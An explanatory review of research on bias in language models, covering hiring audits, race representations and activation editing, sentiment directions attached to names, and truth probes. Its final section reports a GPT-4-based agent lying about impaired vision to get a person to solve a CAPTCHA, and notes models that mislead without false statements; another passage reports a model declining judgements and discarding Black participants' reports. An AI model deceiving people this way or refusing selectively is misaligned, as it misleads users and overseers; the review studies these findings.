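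Others thought the companies had tried to offset prejudice in the training text and had gone too far, which they took as a sign of how crude the training methods are. They added that discrimination in either direction is illegal in many countries, so employers have a reason to want it fixed whatever the developers prefer. Another reader suggested that the models were predicting how a screening system at Meta would behave and imitating it. The study's team replied that this was plausible but didn't explain why asking for only the top 10% often increased the bias.

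The gap persisted even when the instructions explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups, which settles part of this dispute. Whatever the developers wanted, the models were not doing what the user had asked, and the user could not have learned this from the explanations.

Karvonen and Marks count a gap in either direction as bias, but a researcher who starts from social hierarchy, as Blodgett and colleagues do, might judge a gap that favours Black applicants less harshly, because human employers still discriminate against them. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to large American companies, which found a 1.6-point gap in favour of White-sounding names. Gao and colleagues nevertheless hold that a screening system fails the basic requirement of equal treatment if it favours either group. In June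 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The alleged race and gender bias runs in the opposite direction to the bias that Karvonen and Marks found.

### Other models, countries and questions

Gao and colleagues also tested 14 models on matched profiles for real job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Models released from 2024 onwards showed either no clear racial gap or one of up to 3 points in favour of Black-sounding names, and most favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear racial or gender gap. These results are consistent with developers overcorrecting and later improving, but the researchers compared only the models' decisions,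 not how companies had trained them. The prompts were short and required a one-word answer, so a model that showed no gap in this test might still show one when the prompt includes a careers page.

Removing names from résumés does not hide candidates' ethnicity or gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a study set in Singapore, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) turned 100 résumés into 4,000 versions covering four ethnicities and two genders. The versions had no names but included details such as languages and hobbies. Languages alone revealed ethnicity, much as colleges had in the American study, and hobbies and activities helped to reveal gender. Asking for explanations may have made the bias worse, whereas Karvonen and Marks had found that it often reduced bias.

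Changing the question can reverse the result even for the same models. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, whether to hire a candidate and what to pay. Overall, the models were more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, but most offered them less money. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar pay gap in five models, with salary estimates averaging 1% to 2.8% higher for the male version of a résumé, whether the model played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Part of the gap came from words the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in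 only one of four playing the expert. An employer who checked only interview rates could conclude that a model favoured women and miss that it also recommended paying them less.

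## Race: should a model ignore it or recognise it?

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in hiring by editing activations so that every applicant had the same score for race. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) did almost the opposite to reduce a different bias, strengthening the idea of race inside a model that had overlooked it. A developer who read both papers might wonder whether a fair model should ignore race or recognise it.

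### Why leaving race out is not enough

The simplest way to stop a program from using race is to leave race out of its data. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, or blindness. Tschantz (2022) notes in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that few researchers favour it.

The main problem with removing a feature such as race is that other features can stand in for it, as *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) explained. In redlining, for example, a bank limits its services in certain neighbourhoods because most residents are poor or people of colour, and it needs only an address to do this. The paper also cites a study that used the preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men. Deleting his own answer from a social network would therefore probably not have hidden it. A stand-in can have a discriminatory effect even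 if nobody knows it exists.

Dwork and colleagues proposed treating similar people similarly. Someone first decides how far apart two people are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no decision, the rule is then:

difference in chance of approval ≤ distance between the two applicants

If the similarity measure puts two loan applicants 0.1 apart and the first has a 70% chance of approval, the second must have a chance between 60% and 80%. The "awareness" in "Fairness Through Awareness" refers to this measure. Comparing people from different groups may take human judgement, for example about whether the same exam score means the same thing in each group, and that judgement requires knowing who belongs to which group. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be public and open to debate, and admitted that finding one was among the hardest parts of their proposal.

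Editing a language model's activations goes further than leaving race out of the prompt, because it targets what the model has inferred about race from clues such as a name or a college.

But a model that cannot recognise group differences will make mistakes when those differences matter. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of a shop that bans headwear, which American law may require to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating all groups identically. They wrote 16,000 new questions, half of which called for distinguishing between groups. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions.

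Asking models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising real differences. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't have. A general instruction to notice or ignore race is therefore unlikely to work in every situation.

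### Word associations before and after post-training

Sun and colleagues studied a model that seemed to ignore race without anyone asking it to. They compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3, which had only learned to predict text, with the aligned version, which had also gone through post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

They wrote 9,232 prompts based on psychological tests of stereotypes. In an explicit prompt, the model has to state how much it agrees with a statement, such as that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". An implicit prompt lists the two objects, and the model has to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. Other prompts use pleasant and unpleasant words, or words for innocence and guilt. An unbiased model would almost never agree with the explicit statements linking a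 group to something bad. On the implicit prompts, it would pair "black" with the negative word about half the time.

| Llama 3 70B | Base | Aligned | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much worse. Two variations suggest why. When the prompt told the aligned model to consider black and white purely as colours, the implicit bias figure was almost the same, at 93.6%. When the researchers used first names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it fell to 38.5%. A figure below 50% means the model paired the negative words more often with the White names.

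Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, even if the model was treating "black" as a colour and its answers were not about race. This standard is sensible for representational harm, since a person who sees "black" next to "guilty" can't tell what the model was computing. But the result is weaker evidence of how the model would treat Black people, because the pattern reversed when the prompts used names.

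Tests on other models partly support the split between explicit and implicit bias. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) reports that when a question contained enough information to answer it, indirect clues to identity still pushed models slightly towards stereotypes, while explicit labels pushed them slightly the other way. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, found a difference mainly in refusals. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of prompts that asked it to choose between groups for a role or resource, but only 1.6% of prompts that asked it to complete a sentence. When it answered, it gave the stereotyped response every time on the first task and 57% of the time on the second. Asking this model openly about groups therefore produced more refusals but not fairer answers. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026), in *Silenced Biases*, likewise found that safety training can conceal unfair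 preferences that remain in a model.

### Did the model represent a race or a colour?

To see how the models represented the two words, Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They did this on the smaller Llama 3 8B, in three steps:

1. Run the model on an implicit prompt and save the activation for "black" or "white" at one layer.
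2. Ask the model whether a placeholder word refers to race or color, and record the probability of each answer.
3. Ask again with the saved activation in place of the placeholder's own, and record how the probabilities change.

They repeated this for every layer, averaged the changes and calculated a race-blind score:

race-blind score = change in probability of "color" − change in probability of "race"

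If the saved activation raises the probability of "color" from 40% to 54% and lowers that of "race" from 40% to 35%, the score is 0.14 − (−0.05) = 0.19. The aligned model's actual score was 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt said the words were colours (0.189). With names, the score was −0.345, so the model clearly represented race. The base model scored −0.022 on the ambiguous words, so it leaned towards neither reading.

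A test on the 70B models supported the same conclusion. The researchers had each model describe its own activations in words, and on implicit prompts the aligned model produced 74% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model.

Sun and colleagues suggest that post-training taught the model to be careful when it represents something as race, and that the ambiguous words do not trigger this caution. The patching results support the claim that the aligned model treated the words as colours, but they are much weaker evidence that representing race triggers caution. On explicit prompts, the aligned 8B model scored 0.005, so it did not clearly favour race there either. It also gave biased answers to 61.1% of those prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. The researchers therefore looked for the mechanism in a model that mostly lacked the caution they wanted to explain.

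### Adding race to the activations

Sun and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening on the aligned 8B model. They ran it on the text "Race: black and white.", saved the activations for the two colour words, and substituted them for the originals while the model processed the implicit prompts. They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples, each pairing an ambiguous sentence about "black" and "white" with a response that treated the words as races.

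| Change to aligned Llama 3 8B | Implicit bias | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | |
| Injecting race into the activations | 71.2% | 26.1 points |
| Fine-tuning | 42.4% | 54.9 points |

In the paper's detailed results, fine-tuning produced a reduction of 54.9 percentage points. The introduction misreports this as a 54.9% reduction from injecting activations. Injection achieved less than half as much and left the model well above the unbiased 50%.

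Injection is still the better test of the explanation, because it changed only how the model represented two words. It worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18, which suggests that the words' meaning is determined early. The fine-tuning examples taught more than the words' meaning, since one response included the claim that Black and White employees often experience workplace policies differently because of uneven enforcement. The model may have learned to talk about discrimination whenever the two words appeared, which would also lower its bias score.

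Fine-tuning reduced explicit bias as well, from 61.1% to between 0.5% and 15.1%, depending on which layers the researchers trained. When they trained all layers or only the late ones, the model failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time, up from 0.7%. Training only the early layers kept this to 3.7% and reduced implicit bias just as much.

### Removing race from admissions and hiring decisions

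*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) studies the opposite problem, in which a model recognises race and this affects its decisions. Nguyen and Tan gave two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, invented profiles of university and job applicants whose names suggested their race. In the main admissions test, Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names.

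Their bias score measures how much a model's decisions vary when the same qualifications appear under Asian, Black, Latino and White names. It is 0 if all four get the same answer and 50 if the model accepts two and rejects two. The researchers average it over many profiles. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score for admissions from 13.5 to 19.6. Telling it to disregard affirmative action lowered the score to 0, but only because the model rejected everyone.

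Nguyen and Tan next searched Gemma's activations for a race subspace, a group of 500 directions that together represent race. They trained it so that copying this part of the activation from one applicant to another would change the decision as though the applicants had swapped names. In admissions, this gave the expected decision up to 85% of the time. They then tried replacing each applicant's race component with the average across all races and, separately, removing it.

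In admissions, removal lowered the bias score more than averaging did, to 2.6 compared with 5.8. In hiring, removal made Gemma reject everyone. Removing 500 random directions did the same, so the damage probably came from deleting so much of the activation. Averaging lowered the hiring bias score from 8.6 to 5.3. For Llama, the researchers reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

They also tested whether the subspace from Gemma's admissions task worked elsewhere.

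| New setting | Bias score before and after averaging | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3, 2.7 | +4 points |
| Admissions, with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.5, 3.1 | −37 points |
| Admissions, with race stated instead of a name | 22.3, 4.8 | +21 points |

All three bias scores improved, but the comparisons make the results less impressive. In hiring, removing random directions lowered the score to 4.0, almost as much as averaging race did. With the bulleted list, the model rejected almost everyone after the change. With race stated, averaging the whole activation, including the applicants' qualifications, worked about as well as averaging the race subspace. A developer who checked only the bias score would have thought the correction transferred to all three settings.

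Stating race also reversed Gemma's bias. It had favoured applicants with White names, but when the profile gave the applicant's race, it accepted only 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% to 71% of applicants in the other groups. An audit that used only names would have found the opposite bias from one that used only stated race.

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) offer a possible reason for the poor transfer. They looked for individual units that respond to race and ethnicity in three open models, using broad, contested categories. The information was spread over many units and mixed with geography, language and culture. In medical notes, explicit mentions of Black patients' race corresponded to words like "African", while indirect clues such as country of origin corresponded to words like "Haiti" and "Caribbean". Changing the units they found altered some biased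 predictions but left much of the bias in place.

Karvonen and Marks's correction carried over to new material better than Nguyen and Tan's. This may be because it changed every token at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan's changed only the last token at one layer, but the models and tasks also differed.

### Do the two remedies conflict?

The results are compatible if the remedies address different failures. In the word-pairing task, the aligned model did not represent "black" and "white" as words that could describe people, so adding race helped. In admissions and hiring, names made race clear and the models let it affect their decisions, so removing race helped. The 38.5% figure fits this account, because names removed the ambiguity and the aligned model stopped linking the Black group with negative words. This explanation is an inference from separate studies, because neither Sun and colleagues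 nor Nguyen and Tan tried both remedies on the same model and task.

However, recognising race does not guarantee neutral treatment. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on hiring decisions that stated each candidate's race. Aligned models chose Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones. In ten matched pairs of base and aligned models, post-training made a small existing advantage about five times as large. In the model they examined most closely, the shift in favour of Black candidates appeared in the deeper layers. Disabled candidates fared worse after post-training, although the prompts stated their disability just as plainly.

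Making a model take more account of race can also make it more prejudiced. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) reports that strengthening a feature associated with Black people made Gemma-2 models rate patients as more likely to become "belligerent", but the models' written reasoning did not mention race as a factor. A hospital that adopted the remedy from the word-pairing study could therefore make its patients worse off.

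A model can also represent race without race changing its decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B matched mortgage applications with Black and White names and found no racial gap in approvals, but the difference between the two groups' activations grew through most of the network. Adding a large multiple of that difference in the middle layers turned most approvals for applicants with White names into denials. The smallest multiple tested was five times the natural difference, so the result shows that the model could use the information, but not that it would in ordinary use.

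The most recent evidence suggests that ignoring race can become a form of unequal treatment. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, had models guess which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant reported the colour of a second chip, and the model had to say how far it trusted the report, with 0.5 meaning that the report was worthless as evidence. The reports were true 80% of the time, and only the description of the participant varied.

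The gap was widest in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort. It declined to judge Black participants 46% of the time and White participants 9% of the time, often explaining that race should not affect its assessment. Each time it declined, it set trust to 0.5 and so threw the report away. When it did judge, it trusted Black participants slightly more:

overall trust = share judged × trust when judged + share declined × 0.5

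| Participant | Calculation | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 | 0.69 |
| White | 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 | 0.78 |

An auditor who left out the declined cases, as audits often do, would conclude that the model favoured Black participants. The problem did not affect Claude Opus 5, which never declined, or the larger GPT-5.6 Terra, which declined White participants somewhat more often than Black ones. Telling a Luna model to treat the description as irrelevant made matters worse, and it then discarded 63% to 93% of reports from every group. Showing models over twelve rounds whether each report had been true worked much better. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations Arnold and colleagues tested.

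These results support a narrower inference. Recognising race may help a model notice that an answer could demean someone, but what the model does next depends on its training and the task. Researchers could test this by giving a single aligned model both the word-pairing task and an interview decision, using ambiguous words, names and stated race where each makes sense. They would add race, remove race and make an unrelated change of the same size, using patching to confirm what the model represented each time. If the inference is right, adding race should help mainly with the ambiguous words, and removing it should help mainly with decisions about named people. If adding race also narrowed the gap in interview decisions, ambiguity would not be the explanation.

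The answer also matters to alignment researchers, because they depend on models recognising when a rule applies. In the urn experiment, Luna often mentioned race when it dismissed a report from a "Black" participant, but never when the participant was described with the Spanish word "negro". A model might likewise refuse a dangerous request in familiar words but comply with a paraphrase, and a safety test that uses only obvious wording could miss this. Nguyen and Tan's correction stopped working when they turned a paragraph into a bulleted list, so a laboratory that monitors a model with a deception probe trained on one kind of prompt should check that the probe works on others.

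## Sentiment: a learned concept or an absorbed prejudice?

Programs that learn from text also learn to detect sentiment, which is whether the writing is favourable or unfavourable. In 2017 a team at OpenAI was pleasantly surprised to find that a network had learned this without being taught. The same year, Robyn Speer, who worked on a public word embedding, showed that a sentiment classifier built from standard parts also rated people by their first names.

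### One unit in a network trained on reviews

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. The network keeps a running summary of the text in 4,096 numbers, called units. To test whether the units captured sentiment, the researchers trained a linear classifier on them, using labelled sentences from film reviews. The classifier scored 91.8% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, which combined 30 models.

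The classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and one of them accounted for most of its accuracy. On a set of longer film reviews, a simple cutoff on that unit was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at a positive or negative value, the network tended to write reviews with that sentiment, although one sample generated at the negative value began "Great little item."

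OpenAI's team wrote in *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) that it was "very surprised" and suggested that large networks trained to predict what comes next would generally learn such features. The work aimed to improve learning from unlabelled text and was not about safety. Alignment researchers later cited it as early evidence for linear representation, since a single unit is also a direction, the one along which only that unit's value changes.

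The unit was nearly sufficient for classifying reviews, but it wasn't necessary. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, deleted it and retrained the classifier on the other units. Accuracy on the Treebank barely changed, from 91.76% to 91.87%. The unit alone scored 88.52%, and 100 randomly chosen units usually scored higher. Similarly, Gonen and Goldberg found in the same year that removing the most obvious gender direction left most of the gender information in place.

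Donnelly and Roegiest also reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52% by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence. The network's final summary evidently gave too much weight to the end of the sentence.

### An ordinary classifier that rated names

Speer wrote ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying* as a tutorial in which every step is typical of the field:

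1. Download the GloVe embedding, which has vectors for about 1.9 million words.
2. Download a standard list of positive and negative words.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of word apart by their vectors.
4. Score a sentence by averaging the scores of its words.

A word's score is:

score = log(probability that it is positive) − log(probability that it is negative)

A score of 0 means the classifier is undecided. It correctly classified 95% of the sentiment words it had not seen in training. But it gave "Let's go get Italian food" a score of 2.04 and "Let's go get Mexican food" only 0.39. Speer had noticed the same problem in an earlier analysis of restaurant reviews, where Mexican restaurants scored lower for no good reason.

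"My name is Emily" scored 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47. Each score is an average over the sentence's four words, so the scores of the two names differ by about 10.8, roughly the gap between "fragile" (−4.0) and "world-famous" (6.9).

To measure the problem, Speer scored 153 first names in four groups: White, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim. The groups overlapped, and "Alya" scored well above "Hank", but a name's group accounted for 20.8% of the variation in scores. She summarised this with the F-value, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them:

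F = (0.208 ÷ 3) ÷ (0.792 ÷ 149) ≈ 13.0

The 3 is the number of groups minus one, and the 149 is the number of names minus the number of groups. If the groups did not really differ, a value this high would occur about once in eight million tries.

She then repeated the procedure with word2vec (the Google News embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had studied) and with her own project's embedding, ConceptNet Numberbatch. Numberbatch's developers had extended the 2016 debiasing method to cover several kinds of prejudice at once.

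| Embedding | Accuracy on sentiment words | F-value for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 |

Speer concluded that reducing the bias required no trade-off with accuracy. The table shows that a developer in 2017 could have reduced bias without losing accuracy by switching embeddings. It doesn't show that debiasing improved accuracy, because Numberbatch also differs from the other two in its sources, which include a hand-built graph of general knowledge. A fair test would compare Numberbatch with and without the debiasing step. ConceptNet's developers also used these lists of names to check their own vectors for bias, which may have helped Numberbatch on this measure. Speer did not present the problem as solved, and the remaining difference between groups was larger than chance would easily explain.

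Speer's classifier and OpenAI's unit are the same kind of object, because training a linear classifier on positive and negative words amounts to finding a sentiment direction. Speer's direction was a good one, judging by its accuracy on words that express an opinion. The prejudice was in where names fell along it, as in the pleasantness test that Caliskan and colleagues had run on names. Better accuracy on opinion words therefore need not make a classifier fairer to people. Adding 800 neutral words to the training list hardly helped. Speer suggested identifying names and groups of people and giving them no sentiment, or having a person review and correct the inferred scores.

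### Audits of sentiment systems

A single tutorial may not be representative. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 systems that 50 teams had submitted to a competition on detecting emotions in tweets. The researchers wrote 8,640 short sentences, such as "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking", and compared each system's scores for sentences that differed only in the name or other word for the person. The teams did not know the purpose of these sentences until the competition was over.

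| What the system predicts | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Overall positivity | 4 | 29 | 3 |

The direction was consistent, but the gaps were small. Among the 29 systems in the last row, European American names raised positivity by an average of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The race test averages over 20 names in each group, so it hides larger differences between individual names. A gap of 0.01 would rarely change the reading of one tweet, but it could matter more to a business that ranks restaurants or employees by the average of thousands of comments, because averaging doesn't remove a consistent error.

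Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not trace the cause because they didn't know exactly what each team had used. Their own baseline learned only from the competition's tweets, without any embedding, and its scores for the two groups of names differed by less than 0.002. It rated African American names slightly more positive. The more common pattern therefore probably came from embeddings and other resources that the teams had added.

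Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, used almost the same classifier as Speer but scored words for nationalities and religions. They wanted a measure that covers many groups at once and describes what a classifier would do with the vectors. They divide each term's predicted negativity by the total for all the terms, which gives it a share, and then calculate:

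bias = sum over all terms of share × log(share × number of terms)

The bias is 0 when all shares are equal and about 0.15, using natural logarithms, when three nationalities have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. For nationality, GloVe scored 0.62, word2vec 0.19 and ConceptNet 0.01, which supports Speer's choice of replacement. But word2vec had looked slightly worse than GloVe on Speer's names, so a developer choosing between those two would reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

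The measure also doesn't reflect how negative the predictions are overall. Negativity values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give the same shares as 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02, so both sets score 0.15, even though the classifier would call none of the nationalities negative at the lower values. An embedding that made every nationality look equally negative would score a perfect 0.

Language models gave less consistent results. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), effects on the pleasantness test for names ranged from 1.34 in favour of European American names to 1.06 in favour of African American names, depending on the model. Researchers also began to measure sentiment in the text that models write. *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021) reports that text about Muslims and about people with most kinds of disability was more negative than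 text that mentioned no group, while differences by gender were minor.

Names are harder to interpret than group labels, because a model may associate a name with a particular person. *You are grounded!* (2020) ranked first names by how negative the models' continuations of phrases like "Donald is a" were, and marked the names that appear often in the media. Harsh continuations about Donald may reflect what a model learned about one politician, so an audit that includes such names can mistake negative sentiment about a famous person for prejudice against a group. Fame is less likely to explain examples like the one in *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023), where an emotion detector built on a language model gave a sentence about an athletic play a joy score of 0.95 with the name Carl and 0.75 with Jamal.

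### Sentiment stored on commas and names

Interpretability researchers later studied how newer models use sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, examined GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of fairly small open models. They wrote simple film reviews around 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives and used five methods to find a direction that separated the positive reviews from the negative ones. The five directions were similar, and the results carried over to ordinary web text. One such direction even gave sensible readings on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

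To test whether a model used the direction, they selected real film reviews that Pythia classified correctly and erased the direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the share of above-chance accuracy lost was:

(100 − 62) ÷ (100 − 50) = 76%

Erasing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. The effect of erasing the sentiment direction seems to contradict Donnelly and Roegiest, who deleted the sentiment unit with almost no loss in performance, but they then retrained their classifier to use whatever was left. Tigges and colleagues left the rest of the model as it was, so their result shows that the model normally relies on this direction. The earlier result shows that a network can hold the same information elsewhere.

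They also looked at where the model stores sentiment as it processes text. Erasing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a loss of 36% of the above-chance accuracy. Commas have no sentiment, so the model must have been using them to store a summary of the preceding phrase. The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), extends the findings to Gemma, Qwen and StableLM models.

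Names can store such summaries too. In one task, the model read that John hates parties, that Mark loves them, and that both were invited to a gala. It then had to complete "John feels very" with either "excited" or "nervous". Parts of the model copied information from the phrase about John, especially from its comma, to the second mention of "John", where later parts used it. Changing only what the model had stored at the commas weakened its preference for the right answer by 37%, about as much as changing the words before them (38%). When the researchers put more irrelevant text between the phrases and the question, the punctuation became more important than the words.

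The team's long-term goal was to detect dangerous computation such as deception, though they thought the idea of a single "deception direction" might be too simple. Speer's classifier was 95% accurate on the words it was meant for and still gave confident scores to names. Anyone who builds a deception probe could therefore test it on harmless texts that differ only in a person's name, to see whether it flags some groups more often than others.

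### One direction may not be enough

Tigges and colleagues wondered whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or just the main component of several. In October 2026, Du, Shi and colleagues gave evidence for the latter in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They took 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, and had GPT-4o write a positive and a negative account of each in four tones and for four audiences. For each pair, they subtracted the negative account's activation from the positive one's in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

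The averages of these differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction whatever the tone or audience, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. Yet removing that shared direction from an individual difference typically left 83% to 91% of its length. Both can be true because averaging cancels whatever varies between examples. For example, the average of (1, 2) and (1, −2) is (1, 0), which lies along the first axis. But each original vector has a length of 2.24, and removing the part along that axis leaves a length of 2, or 89%.

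Not everything left over is sentiment, since two accounts of an event also differ in wording. But some of it was systematic. For example, it could be used to tell whether a text was formal or casual. Adding the parts related to tone shifted Llama's writing towards the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, while 98.7% of the outputs stayed as positive or negative as the prompt had asked. A fairness audit that measures only the shared direction could therefore miss a difference in tone. If a model wrote equally positive references for two employees but used a more childish tone for one of them, the sentiment scores might match.

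### What sentiment on a name could mean for the person

Storing sentiment on a name helps a model keep track of facts such as whether John or Mark likes parties in a story. The risk is that the name may already have a sentiment score from training. The illustrations by Tigges and colleagues show the sentiment direction responding to proper nouns such as Mitt Romney and Bashar Assad in GPT-2's first layer, before the model has done much with the surrounding text.

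Suppose a text praises two people equally and adds 1.0 to the sentiment score at each name. If one name starts at 0.2 and the other at −0.4, the totals are 1.2 and 0.6. A later layer that uses only the total would represent the second person as less well regarded, despite the equal praise. This is a guess about how bias could arise, and it may be wrong. The model may keep information from the text separate from what it learned in training, or later layers may ignore a name's starting score. The sentiment in the party story is also John's own mood rather than an attitude towards him, and disliking parties does not make him a worse candidate for a job.

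Fairness researchers have come closest to testing this. In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) trained a classifier on 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words to find a pleasantness direction in five language models. They then wrote 4,096 descriptions, each combining 12 labels for traits such as age, race and sexual orientation, and ending in "person". They scored only the word "person", which is neutral, so any difference had to come from the labels before it. In GPT-Neo, "homosexual" appeared in more than 99% of the most unpleasant tenth of descriptions, and "heterosexual" in more than 90% of the most pleasant tenth.

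This shows that a neutral noun can pick up sentiment from a group label, much as a comma picks it up from a phrase. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four newer chat models. Asking a model to review its understanding for stereotypes reduced the overall spread of scores at "person" by 73% to 88% across the models, but in every model, bias grew for some categories.

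Both studies used group labels instead of names, and neither erased the pleasantness direction to see whether the model then treated people differently. No published study seems to have done this for named people. A direct test could combine the two lines of work:

1. Find the sentiment direction in an open model from reviews that contain no names.
2. Choose first names from several groups, matched for how common they are and how many tokens they take up, and leave out names with a famous bearer.
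3. Put each name in the same neutral sentences and record its sentiment score at every layer. Repeat this with texts that praise or criticise the person, and with texts that describe only the person's mood.
4. At the name tokens alone, move every score to the average for all names in the same sentence, and measure whether gaps between groups shrink in the text the model writes and the decisions it makes.
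5. Compare this with equally large changes along random directions, and with removing a race direction at the same tokens.

Using the average for each sentence would keep what the text conveyed about the person and remove only what the name added. Researchers should also check that the model still classifies ordinary reviews correctly and repeat the test with the extra directions that Du and colleagues found.

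If the gaps shrink, the sentiment a model attaches to names is one way a stereotype reaches its output, and developers could correct it there. If they shrink only when researchers remove the race direction, the names' sentiment scores are a symptom, and correcting them would achieve little. The answer may differ between tasks. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black candidates, whereas the pleasantness test on word embeddings favoured White names, so sentiment is unlikely to explain that hiring gap. It more plausibly explains why a model describes Jamal less joyfully than Carl.

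## Truth: what do truth probes detect, and who labels the statements?

Tigges and colleagues hoped that studying sentiment would eventually help researchers detect deception. Other alignment researchers have looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, because a model's answer can differ from what the model represents as true. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives the example of an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have impaired vision. The agent had written in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot.

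The written reasoning exposed that lie, but other false answers leave no such evidence. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people learns to repeat their misconceptions, and that a model trained on people's ratings may make errors the raters cannot detect. A truth direction might let researchers check answers on subjects they don't know well enough to judge.

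Marks and Tegmark also cite a finding that models give more false answers when the prompt describes the user as less educated. They treat this as a sign that models sometimes output statements they internally represent as false. A fairness researcher would also see this as worse service for people with less schooling. A truth probe could help show whether the model had the right answer available when it gave those users the wrong one.

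### Truth, belief, honesty and common opinion

A probe that separates true statements from false ones could be detecting any of several things. The popular idea that medieval scholars thought the Earth was flat illustrates this ambiguity.

| Concept | What it asks about this claim |
|---|---|
| Truth | Did the scholars think so? (No, they thought it was round.) |
| Common opinion | Do most people today think they did? |
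| The model's belief | Does the model represent the claim as true, and use that when it answers? |
| Honesty | Does the model's answer match its belief? |

A model that repeats a myth it has learned is wrong but honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) therefore first establishes what a model believes, by checking that its answers to related questions agree, and then judges whether it has lied. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can also reliably mislead people without saying anything false. A perfect truth probe would rate each of their misleading statements as true and miss the deception.

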